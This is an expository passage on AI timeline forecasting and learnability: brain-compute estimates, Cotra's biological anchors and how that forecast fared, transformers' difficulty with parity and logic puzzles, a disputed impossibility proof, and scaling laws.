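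Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. The minimum could be much lower, because the best way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way. He noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

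By 2020 a single chip costing about $10,000 could do 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly on schedule. Carlsmith warned that this did not mean human-level AI would come soon, because a computer also needs enough memory and someone has to create the software. In one of his examples, an image-recognition network needed about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as much.

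### One lifetime comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She compared this amount with several natural quantities, which she called anchors. Epoch AI explains that the method treats computation as a key bottleneck, so people can use a measurable quantity to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

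The smallest anchor is the computation a brain does while its owner grows up. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and a person takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity, the total is

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Developers have since passed this figure. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the computation that went into training four language models.

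| Model | Year | Training computation | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 20 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 50 |

PaLM could not do everything an adult can, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. Either the brain does more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, or models trained with those methods learned less from each FLOP than a child does. Carlsmith's range is too wide to rule out the first explanation. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and GPT-5's training used only half that. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second, a lifetime comes to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and GPT-3's training used 30 times as much.

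Cotra did not expect 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to be enough. GPT-3 had trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program by Google DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. So even assuming a lifetime was the right comparison, she set her median a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. She gave this approach only a 5% chance of being right.

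### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Three of Cotra's other anchors describe a network that does about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her estimate for the brain. Judging by the networks of 2020, she expected it to have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> weights. Larger networks need more training examples, and the training compute also depends heavily on the horizon, her term for how much experience the network needs before its performance can be scored in training. Getting that feedback can take minutes for someone learning to answer customer service calls and may take a year for someone learning to plan a long project.

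Suppose the network needs 10<sup>14</sup> examples. If each lasts one second, training takes 10<sup>16</sup> × 1 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. If each lasts a year, or about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, training takes 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP. Cotra's medians ranged from about 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes far fewer weights, about one for each of the 750 million bytes in a human genome, because evolution searched among genomes rather than finished brains. If a network needed one example per byte and each example lasted about five years, training would take about 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP.

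Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She pointed out that a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If the genome anchor were right, it should have cost only about $2.25 million to take a network with a small fraction of a mouse brain's power and train it to learn new video games quickly, but nobody had managed it.

The largest anchor counts the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons. Cotra estimated that neurons evolved about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She assumed that the typical ancestor was a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10<sup>21</sup> of them were alive at any time, each doing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. Together they do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, slightly more than all human brains alive today. Over the whole period, this comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

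| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup>, adjusted to 10<sup>27</sup> | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | about 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | about 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | between the short and long estimates | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | about 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
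| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | above the evolution estimate | 10% |

These are judgements about the methods of 2020, and Cotra said they depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. She also used evidence from outside biology. Training AlphaStar took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much computation could have produced transformative AI, some company would already have done it, so she ruled out anything below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and reduced the probability of anything below 10<sup>27</sup>.

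To get a date, she estimated how fast the price of computation, developers' spending, and the efficiency of their methods would change. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What evolution bounds, and what it leaves out

Only the evolution anchor resembles an upper bound on difficulty, because it counts the computation in the whole process that led from no brains to human brains. The lifetime anchor leaves out the computation needed to find the design of a newborn's brain. The estimates for brain-sized networks are extrapolated from the networks of 2020, and there is no example in nature to show that those amounts of computation are enough.

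Even the evolution anchor includes only the computation done by nervous systems. The worms also had bodies, food and predators. A developer repeating the process would have to simulate a world for the animals or find a substitute that needed less computation. If the world took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, the total would rise from 10<sup>41</sup> to about 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP. Cotra set this problem aside by assuming that developers had suitable data and environments.

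Repeating evolution could also take more compute if intelligence arose on Earth partly by luck. Nobody knows how often evolution fails to produce intelligence, and because of the observation selection effect, our own existence may be little evidence either way. If only one similar planet in a million produces intelligence, a developer repeating the process from random starts would need a million attempts on average, or 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP.

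Cotra nevertheless gave a 90% chance that 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP or less would be enough, and she thought 75% was also defensible. She had good reasons to think that developers could do better than nature. Food supplies set the size of animal populations, regardless of how much computation that used. Animals with useful genes often died by accident, whereas a developer can test each ability directly. The first animals with neurons could not have played StarCraft, but AlphaStar learned to play it with less computation than Cotra estimated for one second of evolution.

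Her confidence therefore came partly from the track record of trained networks. The bound alone would have been of little practical use, since 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP was nearly twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford in 2020.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021, Yudkowsky published an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec and later with Open Philanthropy. He accepted that AGI would come eventually, partly because brains show that the problem has a solution, but thought that biological estimates could not date it. He argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, which people can plot on a graph; how much they know about building minds, which is hard to measure; and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, about which they know almost nothing.

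He also argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that one is a poor measure for the other. A neuron rarely fires more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does in half a second can take at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of steps in parallel. A fast computer can imitate 1,000 parallel steps by doing them one after another, but 1,000 slow processors cannot in general speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. Running a spreadsheet on hardware that does 100 steps a second might take a billion processors, even though the spreadsheet itself needs little computation.

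This is a good reason to think that some program could match the brain with fewer operations. It is weaker evidence about the programs that training finds, because developers train networks on chips that also do thousands of things at once. (A language model does work through a long answer one token at a time, so it makes some use of the computer's advantage.)

Yudkowsky's second reason was that biology is wasteful. Neurons pump thousands of ions in and out to prepare for the next signal, and he estimated that the brain's computation uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. But a brain could waste energy on every operation and still use no more operations than it needs.

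Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions Cotra had not made about how developers would build transformative AI. Others pointed out that deep learning researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain, so the brain's computation may be a better guide than Yudkowsky allowed.

Karnofsky's main defence is in the title of *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If developers could probably succeed with brute force by some date, a cleverer method would only bring that date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply in his dialogue and thought it had some merit, but he answered that such a bound would reveal very little about when AI would actually arrive. Both could be right. A defender who treats 2052 as a soft upper bound should expect AI earlier than that, but the anchors don't show how much earlier.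 Some of Cotra's readers did reason from the bound that her date was too late.

### How the forecast fared

By 2026 people could check some of Cotra's inputs. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) draws on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared real data from Epoch AI with Cotra's forecast and with Tom Davidson's 2023 update. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

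The important quantity is effective computation, the amount of computation developers use multiplied by how efficiently they use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. This was because each year developers used 3.6 times as much computation and their methods became three times as efficient. Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year rather than the actual 200%.

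Suppose the best system of 2020 used 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and transformative AI needs the equivalent of 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. Effective computation would then have to grow by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>.

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to grow by 10<sup>12</sup> |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (expected) | 21.6 |
| 8.3-fold (expected, with only efficiency corrected) | 13.1 |
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 11.7 |

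Correcting the efficiency figure alone removes most of the error. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

Cotra based her efficiency figure mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match one early network halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on that narrow test, whereas nobody could yet test improvements on transformative AI. But efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. These rates are hard to measure because the developers with the best methods often also have the most computation.

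Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised her for this. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had entered key growth rates as single numbers when she should have used ranges. Wider ranges would have put more probability on early dates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect.

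Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon network in the model barely changes the forecast date, because the very large and very small anchors roughly cancel out. He was unsure whether this was good method or good luck. One critic of his essay replied that averaging guesses helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the method that produces them is unsound.

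They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's predicted change of method had happened. Alexander thought it had not, since progress had mostly followed existing trends. The critic pointed to models that improve their answers by computing for longer after training. GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander had also noticed this change but considered it too small to explain the error in Cotra's date.

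Their verdicts are also partly premature. The data show that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but nobody can check her estimate of the computation required until transformative AI in her sense arrives. Alexander judged the corrected forecast partly by its agreement with what people now expect, and those expectations could also be wrong. If the true requirement is 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods rather than 10<sup>35</sup>, growth of 10.7-fold a year would take nearly three years longer to reach it.

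### The brain as a measure of headroom

Forecasters can also use the brain to estimate how much developers could improve their methods. Suppose training a network to match a skilled adult takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a person learns from about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the best possible method needs at least 10,000 times less computation. At a threefold improvement each year, closing that gap would take a little over eight years. The gap would be 100-fold and take about four years to close if the brain does 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, or a million-fold and take nearly thirteen if it does 10<sup>13</sup>. The room for improvement could be larger in each case, because there is no reason to think that people learn as efficiently as physics allows.

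In 2025 the research group Forethought used headroom as an input to a model of what would happen once AI automated AI research. Two other inputs were how much automation speeds up research at first and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Forethought estimated a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

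A simplified version shows how headroom affects such a result. In it, the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. In one case, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, because better AI does better research. In the other, each takes 10% longer, because good ideas run out faster than the AI improves. Progress stops when efficiency reaches its limit.

| Headroom | Years of progress at the recent 10.7-fold pace | Time if doublings get faster | Time if doublings get slower |
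|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.9 | 4.5 months | 16 months |
| Million-fold | 5.8 | 4.9 months | 4.8 years |
| Trillion-fold | 11.7 | 5.0 months | 37 years |

When doublings get faster, headroom determines how much progress the burst produces but has almost no effect on how long it lasts. With 1,000-fold headroom, software alone could produce at most about three years of progress, however quickly the AI worked. More than ten years of progress would require headroom of over ten-billion-fold, much more than the comparison with a human lifetime can establish. When doublings get slower, extra headroom adds nothing to the first year's progress, because the AI doesn't reach even the nearest limit by then.

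To estimate how far software could improve beyond the brain, Forethought asked people which further gains were possible and how large each might be, then had others review the answers. One item covered improvements nobody had thought of. Forethought called these estimates especially speculative. When readers objected that the simulation had used too narrow a range, Forethought agreed that a wider one would be fair and would make very dramatic accelerations more likely. If the range also extended further down, small accelerations would become more likely too.

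## Theory and experiments on what networks can represent and what training finds

Forecasts based on the brain depend on a guess about how well training turns computation into ability. Computer scientists have studied training more directly by proving that a network with suitable weights could do some task, then training networks on the task to see whether training finds such weights. Sometimes it doesn't, even when the task is simple.

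### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known possibility proof about neural networks is the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in several versions around 1990. They showed that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function (one whose output never jumps) to within any chosen margin of error across the whole of a bounded range of inputs, as long as it has enough units.

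A small example shows how this works. Suppose each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. Write *r*(*z*) for such a unit, so that *r*(*z*) is *z* when *z* is positive and zero otherwise. Someone who wants a network that squares numbers between 0 and 1 can use ten units:

output = 0.1 *r*(*x*) + 0.2 *r*(*x* − 0.1) + 0.2 *r*(*x* − 0.2) + … + 0.2 *r*(*x* − 0.9)

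The network's output is a bent line that meets the curve *x*² at every tenth, with an error of at most 0.0025. With 100 units, the largest error falls to 0.000025.

Anyone who knows the formula for squaring can work out this network's weights without training it, but nobody has a formula for running a research project. The theorem guarantees that weights exist for any continuous function, but it doesn't show how to find them, and its guarantee doesn't extend to inputs outside the chosen range.

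The theorem also sets no limit on how many units a network may need. Dividing one input's range into ten pieces takes ten units, but dividing the ranges of 100 inputs in the same way produces 10<sup>100</sup> cells, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Many functions have enough structure to need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't identify them.

Landgrebe and Smith list these theorems among the supports for the argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does, but the theorems support it only weakly. A table with an answer for every possible input would also reproduce any behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and few people would take that as a sign that someone will build such a table. The theorems alone do not even establish that physical law permits a machine to do a research engineer's job, because the network they guarantee might be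 too large to fit in the universe.

### Hand-built weights and trained weights

More specific results deal with transformers, which process their input in a fixed number of layers. For every position in the text, each layer combines information from other positions, a step called attention, and then does a small calculation. People who understand a task well enough can sometimes choose a transformer's weights by hand.

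Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, did this for a simple kind of logic puzzle, then trained a network of the same design on the same puzzles. Each puzzle has facts about someone called Alice, some rules, and a question. For example, Alice is tall and kind, anyone tall is brave, and anyone both brave and kind is calm. Is Alice calm? Answering takes two steps, because the solver must first establish that Alice is brave. The puzzles had up to 30 adjectives, 120 rules and six steps. They all used the same wording, so a solver needed no knowledge of the world and very little of English.

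The network was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues chose weights that made the first of its 12 layers sort the puzzle into facts and rules and each later layer carry out a step of deduction. With these weights, BERT solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

More than 99.99% of puzzles drawn uniformly at random would have had the maximum number of adjectives and rules, so Zhang and colleagues generated training puzzles in two other ways. In the "rules first" method, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the "answers first" method, they decided which adjectives were true of Alice and then picked facts and rules that agreed. Either method can produce any puzzle of this kind. They made 560,000 puzzles with each method and trained one copy of BERT on each set. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles that each copy got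 right.

| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of BERT on logic puzzles from two sources. Each copy was nearly perfect on puzzles from its own source and much worse on longer puzzles from the other, although both sources used the same rules of logic. They then trained BERT on both sets together, and it got 95.6% of new six-step puzzles from the mixture right. When they slightly changed the answers-first method of generating puzzles so that conclusions could follow in more ways, it got only 55.2% right, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

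Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned to use hints in the puzzles instead of logic. One hint is the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first set, "true" was clearly the more common answer for puzzles with more than 40 rules. They could remove this hint by balancing the data, but there were countless others, and removing them all at once would have taken too much computation.

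BERT is small by current standards and had to answer in a single pass, so these percentages are a poor guide to what newer models would score. They still show that training can fail to find weights that solve a task, even when such weights exist. Some setting of BERT's weights solved every puzzle, and the training data could include any puzzle of the kind. Training found different weights because using the hints reduced the training error almost as much as logic would have.

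### Why transformers struggle with parity

Training can also fail because the right weights have to be extremely precise. The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd or an even number of ones. The string 10110 has three ones, so the answer is "odd". This is easy to work out by counting, but changing any single digit changes the answer.

According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a simplified transformer, in which each act of attention picks out only one position, cannot compute parity. Real transformers blend information from all positions. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak wrote down weights with which a transformer of this kind computes parity, but when they trained transformers on the task, they did not get a similar solution.

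Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained the difference. When attention averages over a string of 1,000 digits, changing one digit changes the average by about a thousandth, and later layers have to turn this tiny change into the opposite answer. A transformer can do this with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard spread. When the numbers are nearly equal, rescaling magnifies the small differences between them, but it also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

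In the one-weight network described earlier, the ideal weight was 2, but 1.98 was close enough, giving an answer of 5.94 instead of 6. For parity on very long strings, however, Hahn and Rofin proved that even a tiny random change to the weights will on average change the answers substantially. The proof covers transformers that are wide compared with their depth, as language models generally are. Researchers often picture training as a walk downhill, where height stands for error, and the weights that compute parity would then lie at the bottom of a very narrow pit.

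Hahn and Rofin checked this on strings of 4 to 30 digits with four functions: parity, majority (whether there are more ones than zeros), the first digit, and the average of the digits. For each function and length, they trained ten transformers from different random starts, then added small random numbers to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed. For parity, the change grew steadily as the strings got longer. For the other three functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

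The experiment included only networks that had learned their function, so it does not show how often training fails, but it does show that training sometimes succeeds on short strings. On average over 39 successful runs on parity with 25 digits, the error dropped suddenly just as the network became very sensitive to changes in its weights. This is what one would expect if the weights had reached a narrow minimum of the error.

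The difficulty also depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a string one digit at a time and updates a memory, learn parity easily and can then handle longer strings than those they were trained on. So someone who tested only transformers could wrongly conclude that neural networks are bad at parity.

### How much room a function takes up

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked what share of all possible weight settings compute a given function. They looked at strings whose answer stays the same when any single digit changes. Parity has no such strings, but majority has many, such as nine ones and one zero, which still has mostly ones after any one digit changes. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes this as a difference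 in redundancy, because functions like majority spread the same information over many digits.

Kövér and colleagues proved that, once the input is long enough, a transformer with random weights will with probability 1 have many strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so the weight settings that compute it at every length have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. This is a bias of transformers, because a function chosen at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one such string.

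They call functions without these strings "provably unlearnable", but the first-digit function has none either, since changing the first digit always changes the answer, and transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths in their own experiments. The theorem applies only to long enough inputs, and the strings people use may be too short for it to matter. It also describes the random weights at the start of training, which training then changes. Their experiments add some evidence that the bias lasts, because trained transformers still had it, and the ones trained on parity failed to learn the right pattern.

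A learner needs to prefer some functions over others to do better than guessing on unseen cases, so such a preference is not in itself a defect. Suppose a network has learned the correct answers for 1,023 of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. Those answers don't determine the last one, so a learner with no preferences could only guess it. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) includes the "no free lunch" theorems, which generalise this point, in its survey of limits on AI. They show that if every possible function is equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other on unseen cases.

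Hahn and Rofin observed how transformers fill such gaps. They generated random functions on ten-digit binary strings, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 answers, and had them predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive to changes in single digits than the originals. Lower sensitivity was wrong for random functions, but it could suit much real data, such as film reviews, where changing one word usually leaves the verdict the same. It would suit computer code less well, because one wrong character can break a program.

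### Writing out the steps

Parity becomes easy for a transformer that can write down its work. For the string 1011, it can write the answer so far after each digit: odd, odd, even, odd. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next digit. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to work this way, the solutions no longer needed such precise weights, even for strings of around 300 digits.

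*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that written steps help even when a transformer could in principle manage without them. For parity, weights that solve the problem in a single pass exist, but written steps make a solution easier for training to find. For some other problems, written steps probably extend what the transformer can compute. If a widely held but unproved conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can work out in a single pass, for inputs of every size, whether there is a route between two points in a network of links.

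Hahn and Rofin's networks trained on the correct intermediate answers. For most real work nobody has written down every step, so developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. This works only if some attempts do well. If a problem has 20 steps and the network gets each one right half the time, only about one attempt in a million will succeed, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, about 12% will succeed. So whether reinforcement learning can produce an ability depends heavily on what the network could already do.

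In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using this method on a language model that had finished pre-training. It gave the model problems with checkable answers, but no worked solutions to copy. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its written reasoning became much longer. Researchers still disagree about how much of such a gain comes from new skills rather than more reliable use of old ones.

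### A claimed proof that learning human-like AI is infeasible

The results so far concern particular tasks and networks, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no method of machine learning, present or future, can feasibly produce human-like AI from data. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a kind of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time.

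The imagined engineer has perfect data, can ask for examples of what people do in any number of situations, and can use any learning method. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks something a person might do slightly more often than chance would. If 4 out of 16 possible behaviours would be acceptable in a situation, chance is 25%. The required advantage over chance can shrink as situations take longer to describe, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the description's length. For a situation described by 1,000 bits, an advantage of one in 1,000², or a score of 25.0001%, could be enough. The method also doesn't have to succeed every time. Because this standard is so low, a proof that nobody can meet it would be a very strong result.

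The proof works by comparison with another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that solves every case.

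The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a fast method for solving the engineer's problem.
2. Give it the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

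For example, suppose the method succeeds in one run out of ten, and a successful run produces a program that is right 60% of the time. After 50 runs, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one has succeeded. On 10,000 fresh examples, the program from a successful run will get about 6,000 right, while a useless one will get about 5,000, so they are easy to tell apart. The method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nobody can do that, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast method in the first step cannot exist.

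They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys", which must go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by learning separate abilities and combining them, because that would also be a fast method.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In November 2024 the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step fails. The engineer's method only has to learn from human behaviour. The labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything a person would do, so there is no reason to expect the method to work on them. Guerzhoy points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for the pattern of human behaviour and for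 any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Their proof is valid for a method that can learn every efficiently generated pattern, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples.

Guerzhoy points out that the proof uses no facts about people. Replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would "prove" that no network can feasibly learn to label them, yet networks learned to do this well in 2012. The same argument would also "prove" that a computer cannot learn to tell images of above-average brightness from darker ones, which takes only a simple sum.

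It is a mistake to assume that a particular case is as hard as the hardest cases of the general problem. The same reasoning would wrongly suggest that proteins cannot fold quickly. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For instance, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess. Photographs also have regular structure, which suits some networks particularly well.

To repair the proof, someone would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Van Rooij and colleagues describe it informally, as what people do in various situations, and nobody can derive a theorem about human behaviour in particular from that description. The repair would also need to show that human behaviour contains hard learning problems. The algorithms that people carry out might provide some. For example, people can encrypt messages by hand, and a learner that sees only the messages and the encrypted results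 may be unable to predict the next result. Guerzhoy doubts that such cases matter. If the secret key never appeared in the data, the failure would be obvious and uninteresting. If people worked on paper and the data included their intermediate steps, learning might become easier, as it does for parity.

The conclusion of van Rooij and colleagues depends on the step from arbitrary patterns to human behaviour, which they have not justified. There is also evidence against their conclusion. Children learn human behaviour from limited experience, so at least one kind of learner can do it, however hard its starting design may be to find. Language models already meet a version of the engineer's low standard for one kind of behaviour, writing. A word picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 is rarely one that a person might write next, but a language model's choice usually is.

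Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that such systems look human-like only because people don't test them hard enough. Careful tests do reveal errors that people would not make, as Zhang and colleagues found with BERT. But the theorem's standard is performance slightly better than chance, which a system can far exceed while still making many strange errors.

Guerzhoy thinks people may never find a learning method suited to general intelligence, and says only that nobody has proved that they won't. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated their claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. They relied on the 2024 theorem and did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

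### What testing a trained system proves

Once a system exists, people can find out what it can do by testing it, without needing a theorem about training. A successful test is an existence proof. If a model proves a new theorem, its weights, together with any prompt and tools it had, are enough to prove that theorem.

Testers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a success. BERT's 99.9% score showed that it could answer puzzles from a particular source, but didn't show that it could follow rules. Models can also answer correctly by luck or from memory, so a convincing test uses new problems whose answers are hard to guess. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that a careless test can make a system look more capable than it is.

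A failure is harder to interpret, because the same weights may succeed under other conditions. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's language models a set of arithmetic word problems, and it got 17.7% right. With the same weights, it got 78.7% right when they added the words "Let's think step by step" and let it write out its reasoning.

Repeated attempts can have a similar effect. When DeepSeek had its mathematics model answer each AIME problem many times and took the most common answer, the score rose to nearly 87%. Even rare successes are useful when answers are easy to check. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. This works better for a computer program that must pass a set of tests than for a business plan, which is harder to check.

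Further training can also bring out an ability, though it changes the weights. If a few hundred examples make a model good at a task, the model probably already had most of what the task requires. A result that takes millions of examples is mainly evidence about the training method. DeepSeek's model is hard to classify because its score more than quadrupled after training that included no worked solutions.

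A test score is therefore a lower bound on what people could get from the same weights with the best prompts and tools. An upper bound would require ruling out every other prompt, and nobody can try them all. If a model fails 1,000 independent attempts at a task, testers can conclude that it would rarely succeed with the same prompt and tools, but not that it would also fail with a calculator.

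## Trends in trained systems and the record of forecasts

Researchers have measured regular trends in how networks improve, and forecasters extend these trends to networks not yet trained. But nobody has an equation that predicts a trained network's abilities the way the rocket equation predicts a rocket's speed.

### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling law for language models comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

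error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 ÷ *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. To measure the error, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. A network that was always certain and right would score 0. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can fully predict what people will write.

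| Network | Weights | Tokens | Error due to size | Error due to limited text | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla with 100 times the computation | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The formula implied that a network a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, would do better for about the same computation if trained on nearly five times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that network, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.5% on a large multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that the company had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

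This is close to what an exploratory engineer does, but the numbers in the formula come from fitting a curve rather than from a theory. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed part of the data, refitted the formula and got a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. If they are right, no amount of computation would bring a network of this type down to the 1.81 in the last row.

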